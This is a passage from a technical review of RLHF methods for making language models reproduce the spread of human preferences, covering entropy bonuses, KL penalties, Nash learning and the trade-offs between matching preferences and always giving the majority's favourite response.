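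As a side effect, training lengthened the average response from 108 to 254 tokens for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and the best threshold. The entropy bonus probably contributed, because each extra token adds its own −log π to the total. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a policy can raise its entropy just by generating longer responses, and they divided the bonus by length in their own experiments to prevent this.

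Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to preserve variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model may concentrate on responses above the threshold. The divergence compares pairs of texts with a reward model's scores, so it doesn't show whether minority opinions became more common or whether the outputs matched real people's choices. To find out, researchers would have to sample many answers to opinion questions, group them by the view they express and compare each view's share with survey results. Xiao and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more, but they didn't test any.

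### Training the policy directly on choices

Developers can also aim for p* without a separate reward model by using the policy's own probabilities as the weights in the Luce rule, as Dumoulin and colleagues did. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) took the same approach in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*. They call a model *inclusive* if it preserves the population's distribution and *agglomerative* if it concentrates on the majority's favourite.

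One experiment compared this approach with standard reinforcement learning on a single prompt with two possible one-token responses. People preferred the first response two-thirds of the time, but the reference policy, from which training started, generated it 77% of the time. Standard reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty made the model generate the first response almost always, and a strong penalty kept it near 77%. No penalty strength could have produced the correct proportions, because the reference policy already favoured the majority's response too much. At β = 1, for example, the optimal policy generates the second response 13% of the time, although a third of people prefer it. The proposed approach learned the correct proportions.

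The test shows that a KL penalty can't produce matching here, but it leaves out most of the difficulties of language. With only two tokens, there are no nonsense strings and no paraphrases to inflate an idea's share.

### Alignment as learning a distribution

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) develops the same approach into a general theory. It assumes that there is an ideal language model, π*, and treats people's choices as evidence about it. The probability that someone chooses y₁ over y₂ is

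π*(y₁|x)^γ / [π*(y₁|x)^γ + π*(y₂|x)^γ]

where γ is a positive number. The goal of training is then to recover π*, and rewards are only a means of doing so.

The paper argues that standard RLHF can't reach this goal, however much data developers collect. If they keep β fixed, the reference policy continues to influence the result. If they reduce β towards zero as the data improve, the policy collapses onto a single response. Adding an entropy bonus with coefficient γ removes the dilemma. The optimum becomes

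π ∝ π*^(γ/(γ+β)) × π_ref^(β/(γ+β))

As β falls, this policy approaches π* instead of collapsing. It is a weighted geometric mean, like the one that Dumoulin and colleagues' modified training rule produces.

The paper proves that, without the KL penalty, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the model can represent π* and that annotators see enough of the kinds of responses π* would generate. A small simulation with a ten-token vocabulary agreed with the theory. The error of standard RLHF stopped falling as the data grew, even with the best β for each sample size, while the error of the version with the entropy bonus kept falling.

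The theory doesn't show that π* should equal p*. The labels only determine π*^γ, which is proportional to p*, so a different γ gives a different π* that fits the same labels equally well. Developers therefore have to decide how strongly the ideal model should favour popular responses. They typically choose a γ below 1, which makes it favour them more strongly than people do.

The experiments don't test matching either, because a win rate doesn't measure whether the model generates different kinds of summary in the right proportions. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, adding the entropy bonus raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 72% to 73% for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 82% to 84% for a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Results varied by about one point between runs. The gains are small, but they show that the bonus needn't harm quality.

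### Failures of maximum-entropy training

The version of RLHF in *Beyond RLHF* used both a KL penalty and the entropy bonus in these experiments. Çağatan and Akgün used the bonus without the penalty on the same summarisation task and got the poor results described earlier.

They attribute the difference to how each term responds when the policy drifts away from ordinary text. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows whenever the policy generates improbable text, regardless of its quality, so it doesn't pull the policy back. In their experiments, entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in the runs that stayed stable.

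Two further tests support this explanation, though not conclusively. When the researchers limited each update to a very small change, their middle-sized model (2.8 billion parameters) still failed, so large individual updates were probably not the cause. They also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training penalised entropy. This prevented the failure in the one-billion-parameter model at a learning rate that had previously caused it, but no setting they tried worked for the middle-sized model. The entropy bonus therefore seems to be one cause of the instability, but not the only one.

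The bonus in this study was divided by length and had an adjustable coefficient, so the optimum wasn't exactly p*. The results are therefore evidence about how hard it is to train without a reference policy, not about whether matching is a good goal. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also lists unstable training and limited reward improvement among the drawbacks of adding entropy or KL terms.

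*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes changing how training credits each output, using a method called *inverse probability scaling*. The method compensates for a policy receiving more feedback on outputs it already generates often. In its simplest form, developers divide each output's reward by the output's probability under the policy and hold the result fixed during an update. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. If the reward were exp(r), those probabilities would be p*. For long text, however, the correction could be enormous, since a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would have its reward multiplied by 10³⁰.

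### Why Nash learning can't guarantee matching

Nash learning chooses a policy by having two players compete for people's approval. It can produce varied responses, but usually not in the proportions of p*. In the three-response example, A beats both B and C in pairwise comparisons, so the policy always generates A. Likewise, if people prefer one of two responses by 51–49, the policy always generates the preferred one. The policy mixes responses only when none of them beats all the others, as with the three people whose rankings form a loop.

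In ordinary Nash learning, a player's payoff is the probability that people choose its response over the opponent's. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether using some function of that probability as the payoff could fix this problem. Some functions preserve the rule that a response that beats all others should always win, so they can't match p* in the three-response example. The researchers also prove that no smooth and learnable function can guarantee a single equilibrium that matches the target distribution, even if people follow the Luce rule exactly.

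This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues' theorem, because the games that Shi and colleagues study have no entropy bonus. But developers who adopt Nash learning to handle disagreement shouldn't expect it to represent minorities in proportion to their size.

### Questions with one right answer

A matching policy copies annotators' mistakes. Suppose a factual question has one right answer and one wrong one, and annotators choose the right one 80% of the time because some of them misread or guess. A matching policy gives the wrong answer to one user in five. A policy that always gives the majority's choice would be right every time, because most annotators still chose the right answer. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and say that matching should apply only to prompts where the response depends on opinion or preference. However, their training objective doesn't distinguish those prompts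 from others, and many requests involve both fact and taste. For example, someone who asks for a dinner recipe may be happy with any of several dishes, but a recipe that includes chicken has to cook it safely.

Whether concentrating on the majority's choice is better depends on the kind of mistakes annotators make. If their mistakes are random, the most popular answer is usually right. If they share a bias, standard RLHF can amplify it. Suppose that 55% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers because it looks more thorough. A matching policy generates the longer answer 55% of the time, while standard RLHF with β = 0.1 and a reference policy under which both answers are equally likely generates it 88% of the time.

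The harm from generating responses in proportion to preferences depends on why people disagree. Inconsistency is sometimes a mistake, but when people waver between two answers because both are good, generating either does little harm.

### When the user sees one reply

Even on questions of taste, matching does worse than always giving the most popular response if success means pleasing as many people as possible with one reply. Suppose we compare a policy that always generates A with one that draws from p*. Half the time both produce A, which counts as half a win. The matching policy produces B 30% of the time, and people then choose A with probability 0.625. It produces C the remaining 20% of the time, and people then choose A with probability 0.714. The policy that always generates A therefore wins

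0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.714 = 0.58

or 58% of comparisons. A developer who judges models by win rate would therefore reject the matching policy, even if it represented people's preferences perfectly.

The gap looks larger if each user has one fixed favourite and we count how often they receive it. Always generating A gives 50% of users their favourite. A matching policy does so with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. Matching can never do better on this measure than always generating the most popular response, because its success rate is a weighted average of the responses' shares, which can't exceed the largest share.

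The matching policy's 38% is spread more evenly across users, however. People who want A get it half the time, people who want B 30% of the time and people who want C 20% of the time. If the policy always generates A, half of users never get what they want. Matching is the best policy if we measure success by the average logarithm of each user's chance, which treats a chance of zero as infinitely bad. The corresponding geometric mean is 36% for matching, 33% for a uniform policy and zero for always generating A. A developer who wanted every group to have the same chance would choose the uniform policy, although it gives only a third of users their favourite.

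The dispute is partly about values. Giving everybody the majority's choice maximises the number of satisfied users, while generating responses in proportion to preferences satisfies fewer users but leaves no group out entirely. A system with some information about the user could avoid much of this trade-off by matching that person's preferences instead of the population's.

### When the user sees several replies

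Matching looks much better if a user can ask for several replies and keep the best one. More copies of A don't help anyone who wants B or C, but each new draw from p* may produce something different. The table shows how often the user's favourite appears at least once.

| Number of replies | Always A | Independent draws from p* | Different replies, most popular first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
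| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 87% | 100% |

Matching does better than always giving the most popular response once the user sees at least two replies. But independent draws often produce the same response, so a model that deliberately offers different responses does better still. Showing A and B includes the preferred response for 80% of users, compared with 60% for two matched draws.

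When replies are drawn independently, matching is slightly worse than the best policy in this example. For two replies, the best policy generates A, B and C with probabilities of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03, and reaches 61% of users. For five replies, the best policy uses probabilities of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, and reaches 88%. The best policy spreads its probability more evenly as the user sees more replies.

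Cai and Zheng prove that a policy offering k replies can achieve a win rate of at least k/(k+1) against any model that offers one. This policy also needn't match p*. They find it with a game in which k + 1 players use the same policy and each submit one response. A player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others, so each player wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time. At equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to another policy, so any outside model also wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time against k replies.

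Matching doesn't offer the same guarantee because p* records only first choices. Suppose a population has ten equal-sized groups, each with a different favourite, and everyone's second choice is the same compromise. A matching policy never generates the compromise. Two draws from it include a given user's favourite only 19% of the time, so a rival that always offers the compromise wins the other 81% of comparisons. Cai and Zheng's policy takes second choices into account and, with two replies, would win at least two-thirds of comparisons.

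Always giving the majority's favourite can fail too. Cai and Zheng construct populations in which Nash learning produces a policy that gives only one response, which just over half of people prefer to a rival. The policy's win rate stays near 50% no matter how many replies the user requests.

Designing a policy to give several replies lowers its guaranteed win rate when users read only one. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the best guarantee for k replies still wins at least 1/(k+1) of comparisons when it gives a single reply. For a policy designed for five replies, that is about 17%, whereas Nash learning guarantees 50%. The actual win rate may be higher. A developer would need to know how many replies people usually read before deciding how widely the policy should spread its probability.
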